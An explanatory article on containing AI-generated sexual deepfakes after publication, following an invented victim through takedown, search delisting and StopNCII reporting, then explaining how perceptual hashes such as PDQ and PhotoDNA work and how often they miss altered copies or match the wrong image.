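# Removing harmful AI-generated content after it spreads: hash matching, takedown and provenance

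## What happens when a harmful AI image has already been published?

A sexual deepfake is an image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person nude or in a sexual act that never took place. It is a type of what regulators and researchers call non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of a person shared without that person's consent, whether a camera or a model produced them. Someone can make a deepfake from an ordinary photograph in a few seconds, but removing it takes longer because people copy images freely and each copy may sit with a different host, under different rules.

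Several tools can help contain a harmful image after it is published. In a takedown, the service hosting the image removes it, usually after a report. In delisting, a search engine drops the page or image from its results, but the file stays online at its source. Hash matching lets a service find new copies of an image that someone has already judged harmful. The service turns the image into a short code, called a hash, stores the code in a list, and compares new uploads with that list. It can then block a matching copy before anyone sees it.

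A watermark is a signal hidden in a picture and readable by a detector. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file that gives the picture's origin and editing history. A service may learn from either one that a model made the picture, but not whether the person shown agreed to it, which usually decides whether an intimate image is removed.

### From one post to many copies

In this invented example, Nora is an accountant in her thirties whose portrait is on her employer's website. An acquaintance runs the portrait through a "nudifier", an app that makes fake nude images from ordinary photographs, and posts the result with her name on a large social network. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the technologies behind AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and groups them by function: creation, distribution, then "proliferation and discovery", supported by infrastructure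 and monetisation. Nora hears of the picture only after the creation stage is over.

For the first few hours the image is in one place, and the network hosting it could end the matter by deleting it, but probably doesn't know it should. Because the image is new, its hash isn't on any list, and the network's first notice is likely to be a report from Nora after a colleague tells her about the post. US and UK rules now give the host 48 hours from the report to remove the image, while EU law sets no fixed deadline (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026, *Targeted and Ignored*). People may still be able to see the image in the meantime. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examined the reporting systems of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search, and found that TikTok and X hide a reported post from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone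 else. The other companies did not state what happens to a post while a report is pending.

Nora doesn't have to do all this alone. Helplines such as the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative in the US and the Revenge Porn Helpline in the UK offer support and contact platforms directly. X was the only one of the seven platforms that didn't point people who report an image to outside help.

Two days later the picture is on two more networks and on a forum dedicated to such material. Nora has to report it to each one separately, on a different form each time. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 adults in the US who had reported intimate images of themselves. One described mastering the process on one website, only for the picture to go up on another. The sample is small, and most of the cases in the paper began with real photographs,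 but people report deepfakes through much the same forms.

Hash matching exists partly to cut this repetition. Nora can use StopNCII.org, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL. It computes the hash on her own phone and sends participating companies only the hash, not the image. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recommends doing this as well as reporting the image to the platform. Nora needs a copy of the image to create the hash. A deepfake victim won't already have one, so she may have to save it from the page she wants taken down. The hash also won't help on the forum, because its owners haven't joined the service.

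If anyone can deal with the forum, it is a regulator or a prosecutor. Regulators act on services and rarely on single images. In its *Statement* (2026), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, recommended that certain services adopt hash matching against intimate image abuse. By late October it was investigating the providers of two adult services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Prosecutors can seize a site's address. In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney seized 12 deepfake websites that held sexual imagery of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). Shultz and colleagues place most of the harm on small sites like these, which are often offshore.

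By the end of the week, search engines have indexed the forum page, and anyone who types Nora's name may find it. A search company can remove the result without the host's help. Signed-in Google users can mark an image result as a sexual image of themselves, state that it is fake, and ask the company to remove later duplicates and filter similar searches. Wong (2026) reports in *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* that users have been able to report several images on one form since February 2026. Delisting does not remove the image from the forum page, and Google warns that people may still reach it there, through social media or through another search engine.

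A page can also remain in a search index after it has been taken down. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, found 47 records from a seized deepfake domain in Google's index more than a month after the seizure. The exposure may be limited, because the researchers could not bring up those records through an ordinary Google search, according to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026).

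Meanwhile, some viewers have saved the picture to their phones or passed it on in private chats, where neither Nora nor anyone helping her can see it. Harlan and colleagues note that hash matching through StopNCII cannot detect content in private or encrypted channels. A court can punish the acquaintance, and it can make a company identify an anonymous sender, though slowly. One of the 13 interviewees waited almost seven weeks to learn who had been sending messages through Instagram, while her lawyer pursued lawsuits in different states. A conviction does not remove the copies, and Qiwei and colleagues write that US law has no mechanism for finding and removing duplicates on the victim's behalf when the perpetrator faces legal consequences.

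A month later, a stranger who saved the picture posts it again. The upload should fail on a network that uses the StopNCII list. Anywhere else, Nora has to start again with a new link and a new report. One participant in the interview study had a similar problem after asking Google to remove links to stolen photographs. Each time, the websites noticed and put the pictures up again. The participant filled in the removal form four to six times, about every 48 to 72 hours, and some pictures were back within a day.

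### Known content and new content

The acquaintance's first post and the stranger's re-upload may be the same file, but they require different work from the service. On the first day, a reviewer had to decide whether the picture was sexual, whether it showed an identifiable person, and whether that person had consented. The reviewer couldn't tell from the picture whether Nora had consented and had to rely largely on her word. Once someone has made that decision and put the picture's hash on a list, the picture is *known content*, and software can recognise copies without anyone looking at it again. *New content* is everything that no one has yet judged.

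An image can be known on one site and new on another. Nora's picture is known on a network that checks the list but new on the forum. If the acquaintance makes a second picture from the same portrait, that picture is new everywhere, even though for Nora it is the same abuse. Generators make such variants easy to produce, which is why Harlan and colleagues treat them as a particular burden of AI-made NCII, because the victim has to find and report them again.

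Services often make mistakes when they judge new content, both removing acceptable material and leaving up harmful material. Harlan and colleagues cite figures showing that Meta's users appealed 894,000 decisions against adult nudity and sexual activity in the last three months of 2025, and that the company later restored 750,000 of those pieces. These figures don't give a general error rate, because people tend to appeal decisions they think are wrong. They also cover all adult nudity, most of which has nothing to do with deepfakes. Matching known content avoids most of this judgment, though perhaps not all of it. Under the UK measures, as Ofcom describes them, a service uses hash matching to detect a suspect image and then judges whether the image is illegal.

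### Three measures of undoing

"The image came down" can mean several things, and it helps to keep three quantities apart.

*Exposure prevented* is the number of additional views an image would have received if it had not been removed. If it would have drawn V₀ views in total and drew V₁ before removal, the exposure prevented is V₀ − V₁, or (V₀ − V₁)/V₀ as a share. Suppose Nora's picture would have reached 10,000 views on the first network, but the network deletes it at 7,000. Removal has then prevented 3,000 views, or 30%. Nobody can observe V₀ for a removed image, so researchers have to estimate it from how similar posts gather views over time. The result depends heavily on how early the post is deleted.

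*Copies remaining* is the number of copies that other people can still open on a given date. A page that a search engine has delisted still counts, because anyone with the link can open it. Any count is a minimum, since it includes only the copies that a searcher found and leaves out files on strangers' phones.

*Re-uploads blocked* is the share of attempts to repost a known image that services stop. If people try to repost Nora's picture ten times and services block eight attempts, the share is 80%. Companies can easily count the attempts they stopped, but missed copies are harder to count because the system treats them like any other upload. If a company publishes only the number of blocked uploads, readers can't calculate the share because they don't know the total number of attempts.

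A service can achieve one of these without the other. If the first network had deleted Nora's picture within an hour, it would have prevented nearly all the exposure it could, but the copy on the forum would still be online, where anyone could repost it. Blocking every re-upload does nothing about the views the original received before Nora reported it.

Removing an image does not undo earlier views or delete copies people have saved. One woman in the interview study had her photograph on Tumblr for two weeks before the company acted. By then people had shared and downloaded it so often, she said, that "there was no coming back from that". The fear that an image will resurface continues after the takedown, and Ofcom lists that fear among the things that make the abuse worse. Some interviewees chose not to find out whether new copies had appeared. Those who could say how long it took before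 they were able to stop reporting gave answers from several hours to two or three years, and two of the 13 were still reporting. Copies may well have remained after the others stopped.

A victim who does not search for an image cannot know where it is or how far it has spread. But Harlan and colleagues warn that repeated searches for one's own images can register as engagement and push them higher in results. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a woman whose partner had raped her while she was unconscious described other women who suspect the same happened to them and feel they must start "trawling the internet" for pictures of themselves. Ofcom responded that a victim should need to report an image only once, after which its hash can go to every site in scope. This does not help with an image the victim has never seen, because there is nothing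 to hash.

### Why the evidence comes mostly from sexual deepfakes

EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, repeats a widely cited estimate that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of those depict women. The estimate covers only videos and doesn't measure how many people see each one, but pornographic deepfakes seem to far outnumber every other kind.

The larger reason is that lawmakers and companies have set up systems for removing intimate images, and these systems produce records. They include reporting forms backed by a legal deadline, a shared hash list, and regulators who ask services for evidence. X counted 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024. Reddit counted 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. Outsiders can also run tests, and Hindi (2026) describes one in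 which researchers reported AI-made nudes to X and compared how fast different kinds of report worked. Records for child abuse material and terrorist content go back further, and they provide figures where none exist for non-consensual intimate images.

The rules for removing political fakes and cloned voices are much weaker. As the FTC explains it, the US removal duty covers intimate images, real or fake, so a fabricated speech by a candidate falls outside it. Google does not remove content under its NCII policy unless it meets the policy's definition, and refers people to local law, such as privacy or copyright law. Political fakes are also harder to judge. The central question for a sexual deepfake is consent, which the person depicted can answer, but a reviewer of a fake speech may have to decide whether it is satire, whether viewers will think it is real, and whether that matters, often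 in the middle of an election. A cloned voice on a phone call may leave nothing online to remove. Findings about how copies spread and how software recognises them probably apply in part to political fakes and cloned voices. Findings about how quickly companies act apply much less, because companies have no comparable duty to remove this content.

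## How does a perceptual hash recognise a copy?

Once a reviewer has judged Nora's picture, the service needs software to spot the next copy. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, which computes a short code from the bits of a file. Identical files always give the same code, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Cole (2026) explains in *Similarity at scale* that designers build in this "avalanche effect" so that nobody can learn anything about a file from its code.

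That property makes cryptographic hashes a poor fit for pictures that people pass around. Social networks compress and resize uploads, and people take screenshots of pictures or save them in other formats. The stranger who reposts Nora's picture a month later may well have a file that shares almost no bytes with the original, even though the two look the same.

A perceptual hash is computed from the picture as it appears on the screen, and similar pictures give similar codes. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, converted 225,887 images from Australian police investigations into randomly chosen file formats. Converting a file normally breaks a cryptographic match, but almost 95% of the converted images kept the same perceptual hash. The perceptual hash took about 0.08 seconds for most images on a laptop, compared with 0.02 seconds or less for MD5, a cryptographic hash.

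### PDQ, step by step

That test used PDQ, a hash that Facebook (now Meta) released as open-source code in August 2019. The company said in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) that it had built PDQ from its experience of detecting abuse across billions of posts. Because the code is public, outsiders can follow every step and measure the results.

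Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) introduces the idea with a much simpler hash than PDQ. This hash shrinks a greyscale picture, divides it into a 5×5 grid, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, giving a 25-bit code. Compressing the picture hardly changes which squares are brighter than average, so the code hardly changes either. PDQ works on a similar principle but uses waves instead of squares.

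PDQ first shrinks the picture to at most 512 pixels a side and replaces each pixel's colour with a single brightness value. It then blurs the result and reduces it to a 64×64 grid, whatever the size of the original.

The next step is a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Think of the grid as a landscape in which bright cells are hills and dark cells are valleys. Any such landscape is the sum of 4,096 standard patterns. Some are a single broad slope from one side to the other, and others are ripples that change at nearly every cell. Each pattern has a weight, which measures how much of it the picture contains. If g(x, y) is the brightness of the cell in column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 63, then the weight of pattern (u, v) is, apart from a constant factor,

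C(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ g(x, y) · cos(π(2x + 1)u / 128) · cos(π(2y + 1)v / 128)

Here u is the number of half-waves across the picture and v is the number down it. Small values of u and v correspond to coarse patterns, such as a pale figure against a dark background, and large values correspond to fine texture, such as hair or fabric.

PDQ keeps only 256 of the weights, a 16×16 block for the coarse patterns. Compression has little effect on the hash because JPEG saves space mainly by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, and PDQ ignores most of that detail.

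Finally, PDQ finds the median of the 256 weights and writes 1 for every weight above it and 0 for the rest. In an example with four weights, 9, −2, 4 and −7, the median is 1 and the code is 1010. If compression changes the weights to 8.6, −1.7, 4.3 and −7.2, the median moves to 1.3 and the code stays the same. A small disturbance can flip a bit only if its weight was already close to the median. Programs usually print the full 256-bit code as 64 letters and digits.

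A picture of a blank wall gets an unreliable hash. It has almost no pattern, so slight noise decides which weights end up above the median. PDQ therefore computes a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how much the brightness varies across the 64×64 grid. The documentation for one version of the program, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), quotes Meta's advice to discard any hash that scores 49 or lower.

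Nobody can recover the exact picture from a 256-bit hash, which is part of the appeal of sending a hash instead of an intimate image. But *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) cites research that reconstructed recognisable images from PDQ hashes, so lists of these hashes still need to be protected.

### Distance and threshold

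Software compares two hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The codes 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2. The distance between two PDQ hashes can be anywhere from 0 to 256. The service also needs a match threshold, the largest distance at which it treats two pictures as copies.

McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, measured the distances between the hashes of copies and between those of unrelated pictures. They compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others at random, which gave about 50 million unrelated pairs. They then altered 250,000 of the photographs in several ways and compared each altered copy with its original. They report distances as a share of all bits in the hash, so multiplying by 256 gives the number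 of bits for a PDQ hash.

| Pair of pictures | Average share of bits that differ | Average distance in bits | Standard deviation in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and heavily compressed copy | 0.0094 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Original and copy enlarged to 150% | 0.0237 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Original and 96-pixel thumbnail | 0.0721 | 18.5 | 7.2 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 0.5000 | 128 | 8.2 |

If each bit in the hashes of two unrelated images were set by a separate coin toss, the distance between the hashes would average 128, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The measured standard deviation in the last row, 8.2, is very close to that, so hardly any of PDQ's bits repeat one another, as a designer would want.

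Meta recommends treating two pictures as a match when their distance is 31 or less. On average, all three kinds of copy in the table fall within that limit, and unrelated pairs are nearly 12 standard deviations above it. If the stranger's copy of Nora's picture has been heavily compressed and its hash now differs from the listed one by 4 bits, the network's software would report a match. An unrelated holiday photograph would probably differ by 110 to 145 bits, and the software would let it through.

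Some sources, including Dalins and colleagues, give the threshold as 30 instead of 31. The difference hardly matters, because PDQ distances are almost always even and a distance of exactly 31 is rare. The median splits the 256 weights in half, so a hash normally has 128 ones and 128 zeros. When two hashes have the same number of ones, each position where only the first has a 1 is matched by another where only the second does, so the number of differing positions is even.

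Some pairs were far from the average. The worst compressed copy differed from its original in 114 bits, about as many as an unrelated photograph would. It may have been one of the nearly blank pictures that the quality score is meant to filter out. The closest "unrelated" pair differed in only 10 bits. McKeown and Buchanan had removed only files that were identical in every bit, so a few near-copies may have stayed in the collection.

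Each service chooses its own threshold. Raising it catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures, and Ofcom notes that the right balance depends on the use. The same re-upload of Nora's picture could therefore match on one network and go undetected on another, even if both hold the same hash.

Outsiders know much less about two other well-known hashes, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and Microsoft licenses it to eligible organisations, such as technology companies and police forces. Apple developed NeuralHash for the same purpose, to run on its customers' devices. McKeown and Buchanan left PhotoDNA out of their tests because they couldn't readily obtain it, and Kazempourradi and colleagues left out both hashes because of their licences.

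### Video

A service can hash a video as a file or as a sequence of pictures. Hashing the file is much easier, and many systems do that. In 2022, Ofcom reported that StopNCII used PDQ for images and MD5 for videos. If the acquaintance had made a clip of Nora, an MD5 hash would find only exact copies of the file and would miss a copy that a network had compressed on upload.

Meta's open-source matching software, Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, uses the same pair of methods. According to Meta's *Goals and non-goals*, the developers left out matching by frames because a long video produces more hashes than a short one, and the software would have to store the hashes in several formats to search them properly.

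Matching by frames means taking still pictures from the video at regular intervals and hashing each one. Microsoft's PhotoDNA for Video, released in 2018, works this way. It can find a known clip even after someone has edited it or embedded it in a longer video, according to Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*. A related method, vPDQ, applies PDQ to the frames. The version Kazempourradi and colleagues tested takes one frame per second and counts how many have a hash within 31 bits of one from the listed video. If 24 of the 30 frames from a 30-second upload match, the score is 80%.

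Meta's other video method, TMK+PDQF, compresses the whole clip into a single record. It samples 15 frames a second and runs PDQ on each, but skips the last step, which would turn each frame's 256 weights into ones and zeros. It then averages the weights over time in two ways. A plain average over all the frames takes up one kilobyte and is used as a quick first test. A set of weighted averages, about 256 kilobytes, also records when things happen in the clip, and the software uses it only if the first test finds a likely match. Both tests give a similarity score, so here a higher number means a closer match, and the recommended threshold is 0.7. By 2023, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a consortium of technology companies, was using this method for videos (GIFCT, *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, 2023).

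Software cannot compare hashes made by different functions, so a company that uses one video hash format gets no help from a list in another. Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes how the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the non-profit Thorn addressed this by rehashing more than 220,000 known abuse videos into formats that Google's and Meta's systems could use.

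That repair requires the original files, which StopNCII never receives. If it moved its video list from MD5 to a frame-based method, victims would probably have to hash their videos again, and some may no longer have them.

### Sound

Audio fingerprints apply the same idea to recordings. Chromaprint, an open-source program for identifying music, works out which of the 12 notes of the scale are sounding at each moment and stores the sequence as a list of numbers. Shazam compares a few seconds of sound from a phone with a large database of songs and can find the right one even in a noisy room. Early systems needed the whole song and tolerated only small differences, such as a change of file format.

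Most of this technology was developed for music and copyright. It could recognise a known recording of a cloned voice when someone reposts it, but not the voice itself. If someone uses the same clone to produce a new sentence, the new recording has a new fingerprint, just as a second deepfake made from Nora's portrait has a new hash.

### Learned descriptors

A service can use a neural network to describe a picture instead of a fixed procedure such as PDQ's. The network turns the image into a list of several hundred numbers, called a descriptor, and software measures how close two descriptors are. The network's training determines which pictures get close descriptors. SSCD, a network for finding copies, was trained on pictures and heavily altered versions of them, so that each altered version's descriptor would be close to its original's and far from those of other pictures.

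Other networks, such as DINOv2, learned to describe images in general. DINOv2's descriptors capture what a picture shows as well as how it looks. This helps when a copy has changed a lot, but two different photographs of the same object may also match. With intimate images that would be a serious mistake, because one picture of a woman may be a deepfake and another a photograph she chose to publish.

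Kazempourradi and colleagues compared such networks on collections of up to 98,985 images, with thresholds that allowed about one false match in every ten million comparisons. The best specialised copy detectors found 75.5% of the altered images, and DINOv2 found 65.0%. However, the specialised networks were trained on images whose licence forbids commercial use, so companies may not be free to adopt them. Descriptors also take up more space than hashes. The small version of DINOv2 produces 384 numbers per image, about 1.5 kilobytes at ordinary precision, while a PDQ hash is 32 bytes.

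### What happens after a match

Each service decides in advance what a match will trigger, such as blocking the upload, sending the picture to a moderator, or queuing it for a report to an outside body. Moderation software lets the operator set a different rule for each list. In ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a guide to connecting Meta's matching software to the open-source moderation tool Coop, matches with NCMEC's list of known abuse material go to a queue for reports to NCMEC. The guide calls a match with a verified list like this one a strong and reliable signal.

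StopNCII matches need more care because nobody at SWGfL, the charity that runs the service, has seen the picture behind the hash. SWGfL says that partners send a matching image to moderation and then apply their own policies. So when a partner finds a match with Nora's hash, a moderator reviews her picture without a new report from her, but the moderator still has to agree that it breaks the rules.

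Software that checks only new uploads will miss copies that were already on the network when the hash arrived. Meta's documentation lists matching against older posts as a "stretch goal", meaning that the software's design allows for it but it wasn't a main aim.

A hash match can't show whether a picture breaks a platform's rules. A Facebook user posted a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that translates as "Baton and Kick". According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta removed the cartoon 16 months later because it matched a picture in a bank of content that broke its rules on dangerous individuals and organisations. The software had found the same picture, but running the check again could not have determined whether a cartoon about police violence belonged in that bank.

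An image's context can also change from one post to the next. In its comments on the case, the US digital rights group CDT (2022) argued that sharing an image in a new context may be critical to documenting a crisis such as the war in Ukraine. It warned against matching without human review.

A perceptual hash describes a picture as a whole and doesn't identify the objects in it. Ofcom explains that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. A hash also doesn't record how the picture was made. PDQ processes camera photographs and generated images in the same way, so a moderator has to find out by other means whether a model made the picture.

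## How often do hashes miss altered copies or match the wrong image?

A service that compares uploads with a hash list can miss a copy of a listed image or falsely match an unrelated one. Loosening the match threshold reduces missed copies but adds false matches.

Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, measured how often Microsoft's PhotoDNA misses altered copies and how often it matches the wrong image. A PhotoDNA hash is a list of 144 numbers from 0 to 255, so software usually compares two hashes by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) instead of counting the bits that differ. Steinebach used 2,000 photographs of a group of cheerleaders in similar poses, and compared each one with a compressed copy of itself and with all the other originals.

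| Largest distance counted as a match | Compressed copies found | Photographs falsely matched with another |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.6% | 0% |
| 150 | 98.8% | 0% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 0.6% |

At a threshold of 500, at least 19% of the photographs falsely matched another. Steinebach calls a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise because it finds about 99% of routinely processed copies and gave no false matches in his tests. But 2,000 photographs make only about 2 million pairs, as many comparisons as a service with 2 million listed hashes makes for a single upload. Steinebach expects that a service checking billions of images a day may need a stricter threshold, which would miss more copies.

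The pictures most likely to cause a false match are ones that look alike. Steinebach also compared 600 random photographs with a collection of 160,000. The closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph. Next came two photographs from one series, taken a short time apart, and then some of giraffes that had moved their heads between shots. If someone publishes some pictures from a photo session and keeps others private, a private picture on a hash list might match a published one.

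Whether false matches or missed copies matter more depends partly on who has to deal with them. McKeown, Aaby and Steyven (2024), in *PHASER*, cite earlier work on forensic examiners, for whom a false-match rate of 1% is too high but missing 1% of copies may be acceptable. On a network that receives 100 million uploads a day, a 1% false-match rate would mean a million false reports a day. For Nora, each missed copy means another report to file.

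### How many altered copies get through

In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues compared 21 image methods on the same test. They filled a registry, which works like a hash list, with 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings, then altered 2,000 of the photographs in 35 ways and looked up every altered copy.

The researchers looked up photographs that were not in the registry and used the results to set each method's threshold at about one false match in ten million comparisons. They counted a copy as found only if the closest picture in the registry was its original and the distance between the two was within the threshold.

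| Method | Altered copies found | True original was the closest picture |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 49.5% | 57.9% |
| DINOv2, the best openly licensed learned method | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest, the best overall | 75.5% | 91.9% |

These figures are averages that count every alteration equally, but people make some alterations more often than others. All the methods recognised nearly every copy that had only been compressed or resized, and heavier rearrangement of the picture caused most of the misses. If most re-uploads are pictures that someone saved and reposted, like the stranger's copy of Nora's picture, PDQ would probably find far more than half of them.

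The last column of the table shows the effect of the threshold. DINOv2 picked out the right original for 87.2% of the copies, but many of those pairs were too far apart to count as matches. A looser threshold would recover some of them but let in more false matches. When the researchers allowed only one false match in 100 million comparisons, the share of copies matched by the smaller version of DINOv2 fell from 61.2% to 57.1%. Some 64-bit hashes matched no copies at that rate, because unrelated pictures had identical codes too often for any threshold to work.

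Product photographs are an imperfect substitute for intimate images. Many have plain white backgrounds, and sellers reuse designs, so a catalogue may show the same artwork on phone cases for several models. Kazempourradi and colleagues removed such near-copies before scoring. When they kept the near-copies and counted them as different pictures, no method found more than about 24% of the altered copies, because a threshold strict enough to separate the near-copies also rejected many real copies.

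A hash list of intimate images may also match innocent photographs. A "nudified" picture can keep the face, pose and background of the original photograph, so the two images' hashes could be close. If that happened with Nora's picture, a network might flag the portrait on her employer's page. It isn't clear how often this occurs.

Learned descriptors rarely confused different photographs of the same object in this test. The worst method matched only 0.7% of 1,000 such photographs to the wrong picture. A second test on a collection of ordinary photographs ranked the methods in the same order. The gaps between methods were wider, probably because the leading networks had trained on material from that collection. The researchers work for a company that develops provenance software but did not develop any of the methods tested.

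The results for video and sound are less certain. Meta's two video methods, vPDQ and TMK+PDQF, found 57.7% and 63.1% of altered clips. The researchers set the thresholds so that 1% of unregistered clips would match by mistake, but on new unregistered clips the rates were 3.2% and 6.6%. They had only 20 clips for setting the thresholds, and many came from the same few films. Chromaprint, the music fingerprint, found 70.4% of altered recordings and wrongly matched 1.6% of unregistered ones.

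These tests use ordinary alterations. Some studies find that people can deliberately deceive widely used hashes, but *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) found three of them fairly robust. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to strengthen learned hashes without retraining them. Part of that defence changes a picture slightly before its owner publishes it, so that part can't help someone whose picture an abuser published.

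### From one comparison to 100 million uploads

An error rate of one in a billion sounds negligible, but software compares each upload with every hash on the list. If the list holds N hashes and each comparison has a probability p of giving a false match, the expected number of false matches per upload is

E = N × p

With 2 million hashes and an error rate of one in a billion, E is 2,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.002. That is two false matches for every thousand uploads, or 200,000 a day on a network that receives 100 million uploads a day. In the next table, only the error rate changes.

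| False matches per comparison | Expected per upload | Expected per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 20 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.00004 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.000002 | 200 |

The first row uses the benchmark's rate of one false match in ten million comparisons. That rate was tolerable there because the registry was small, and 98,985 comparisons per lookup give about 0.01 false matches. The researchers checked PDQ's threshold with 26,820 fresh lookups of unregistered pictures, and 267 (1.0%) produced a match. Under the formula, every hash added to a list raises the number of false matches even if nobody changes the threshold, so a list 20 times as long would produce about 20 times as many.

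The false-match rate p has to be measured, because people take and share pictures that resemble one another, and the hashes of those pictures can be much closer than chance would predict. If the bits of unrelated PDQ hashes behaved like separate coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would fall within Meta's recommended 31 bits less than once in a trillion trillion trillion comparisons. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million "unrelated" pairs, and the closest was only 10 bits apart. Since the rate depends on what people upload as well as on the hash, a service can't assume that a rate measured on one collection will hold for its own.

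Estimates of false matches also depend on whether a published rate is per comparison or per upload. *SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation in encrypted messaging, lists published false-match rates for perceptual hashes from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 100 million. It applies the lowest rate to an estimated 4.5 billion images shared on WhatsApp each day, counting each image once, and calculates about 135 false matches a day. If that rate were per comparison, checking the same images against a list of 2 million hashes would produce 270 million false matches a day. A service using a cryptographic hash could expect to run for longer than the age of the universe without a false match.

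A service can cut false matches with a second check that lines up the two pictures and looks for shared details. When Kazempourradi and colleagues added such a check to PDQ, false matches fell from 267 to 134, and the share of altered copies found fell from 49.5% to 48.1%. But they concluded that it gave no real advantage in their test, because most of the remaining false matches were near-copies whose details also lined up. The check needs the original picture, so it wouldn't work with hashes from StopNCII.

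### PhotoDNA's quoted error rates

Organisations have quoted several very low false-match rates for PhotoDNA. ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, gives 1 in 10 billion. The European Commission told the European Parliament and the Council in 2023 that the rate was "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Steinebach mentions a claim by NCMEC of less than 1 in 1 trillion, which he suspects mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions.

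Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced the Commission's figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA. The report doesn't explain how Farid reached the number, and they know of no independent, rigorous evaluation that has confirmed it. They found the same figure in a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid wrote in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. The list required the technology to misclassify an image no more than once in 50 billion and to classify at least 99% of abuse images correctly. The figure may therefore have begun as a target, though someone may have tested it later.

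In the SafeToNet Foundation's podcast *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), Farid said that any one of the 2008 requirements would have been impossible to meet with the technology of the time, and even in 2021. He seems to have been talking about software that recognises abuse in previously unseen pictures, so his remark is weak evidence about matching known copies.

It is also unclear whether the quoted figure of 1 in 50 billion is a rate per upload or per comparison. If it is per upload, a network with 100 million uploads a day would have one false match about every 500 days. If it is per comparison, the same network with a list of 2 million hashes would have 4,000 false matches a day. The 2008 wording refers to misclassifying an image, which suggests a rate per upload.

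Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA with leaked code, because Microsoft has never published the algorithm. They compared 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with one another. At the stricter of two thresholds that earlier researchers recommended, PhotoDNA produced one false match and missed 24.1% of the pairs that should have matched. At the looser threshold, it produced 32 false matches and missed 17.8%. After talks with Microsoft, they wrote that their results hold for the version now in use.

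They concluded that PhotoDNA falls short of the 2008 requirements by many orders of magnitude. Part of that gap comes from the unit used to measure the error rate. After they set aside duplicates, about 198,000 photographs remained, which make nearly 20 billion pairs. One false match in 20 billion comparisons is not far from the required 1 in 50 billion, but with only one false match, the true rate could be several times higher or much lower. At the looser threshold, the rate was about 1 in 600 million comparisons.

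The same results imply a much higher rate of false matches per upload. For a list of 2 million hashes and 100 million uploads a day, the formula gives about 10,000 false matches a day at the stricter threshold and more than 300,000 at the looser one. These estimates assume that every upload is a photograph of a face. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no false matches when they ran the test on photographs without people.

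The paper also projects that with 100 million images the false-match rate would reach 0.51% at the stricter threshold and 16.1% at the looser one. Those figures are for comparing each image with all the others, which is equivalent to checking it against a list of 100 million. The rate a service should expect depends on the length of the list it checks uploads against.

Steinebach found no false matches at thresholds up to 200, but his larger test made about 96 million comparisons, so he would most likely have seen none even at a rate of 1 in 600 million. He also missed fewer copies, about 1% against 24%, probably because the studies differed in what they counted as a copy. Steinebach made his copies from the originals, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel searched for lookalikes already in the collection. Those included separate photographs of a person in nearly the same pose, which a service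 might not want to match.

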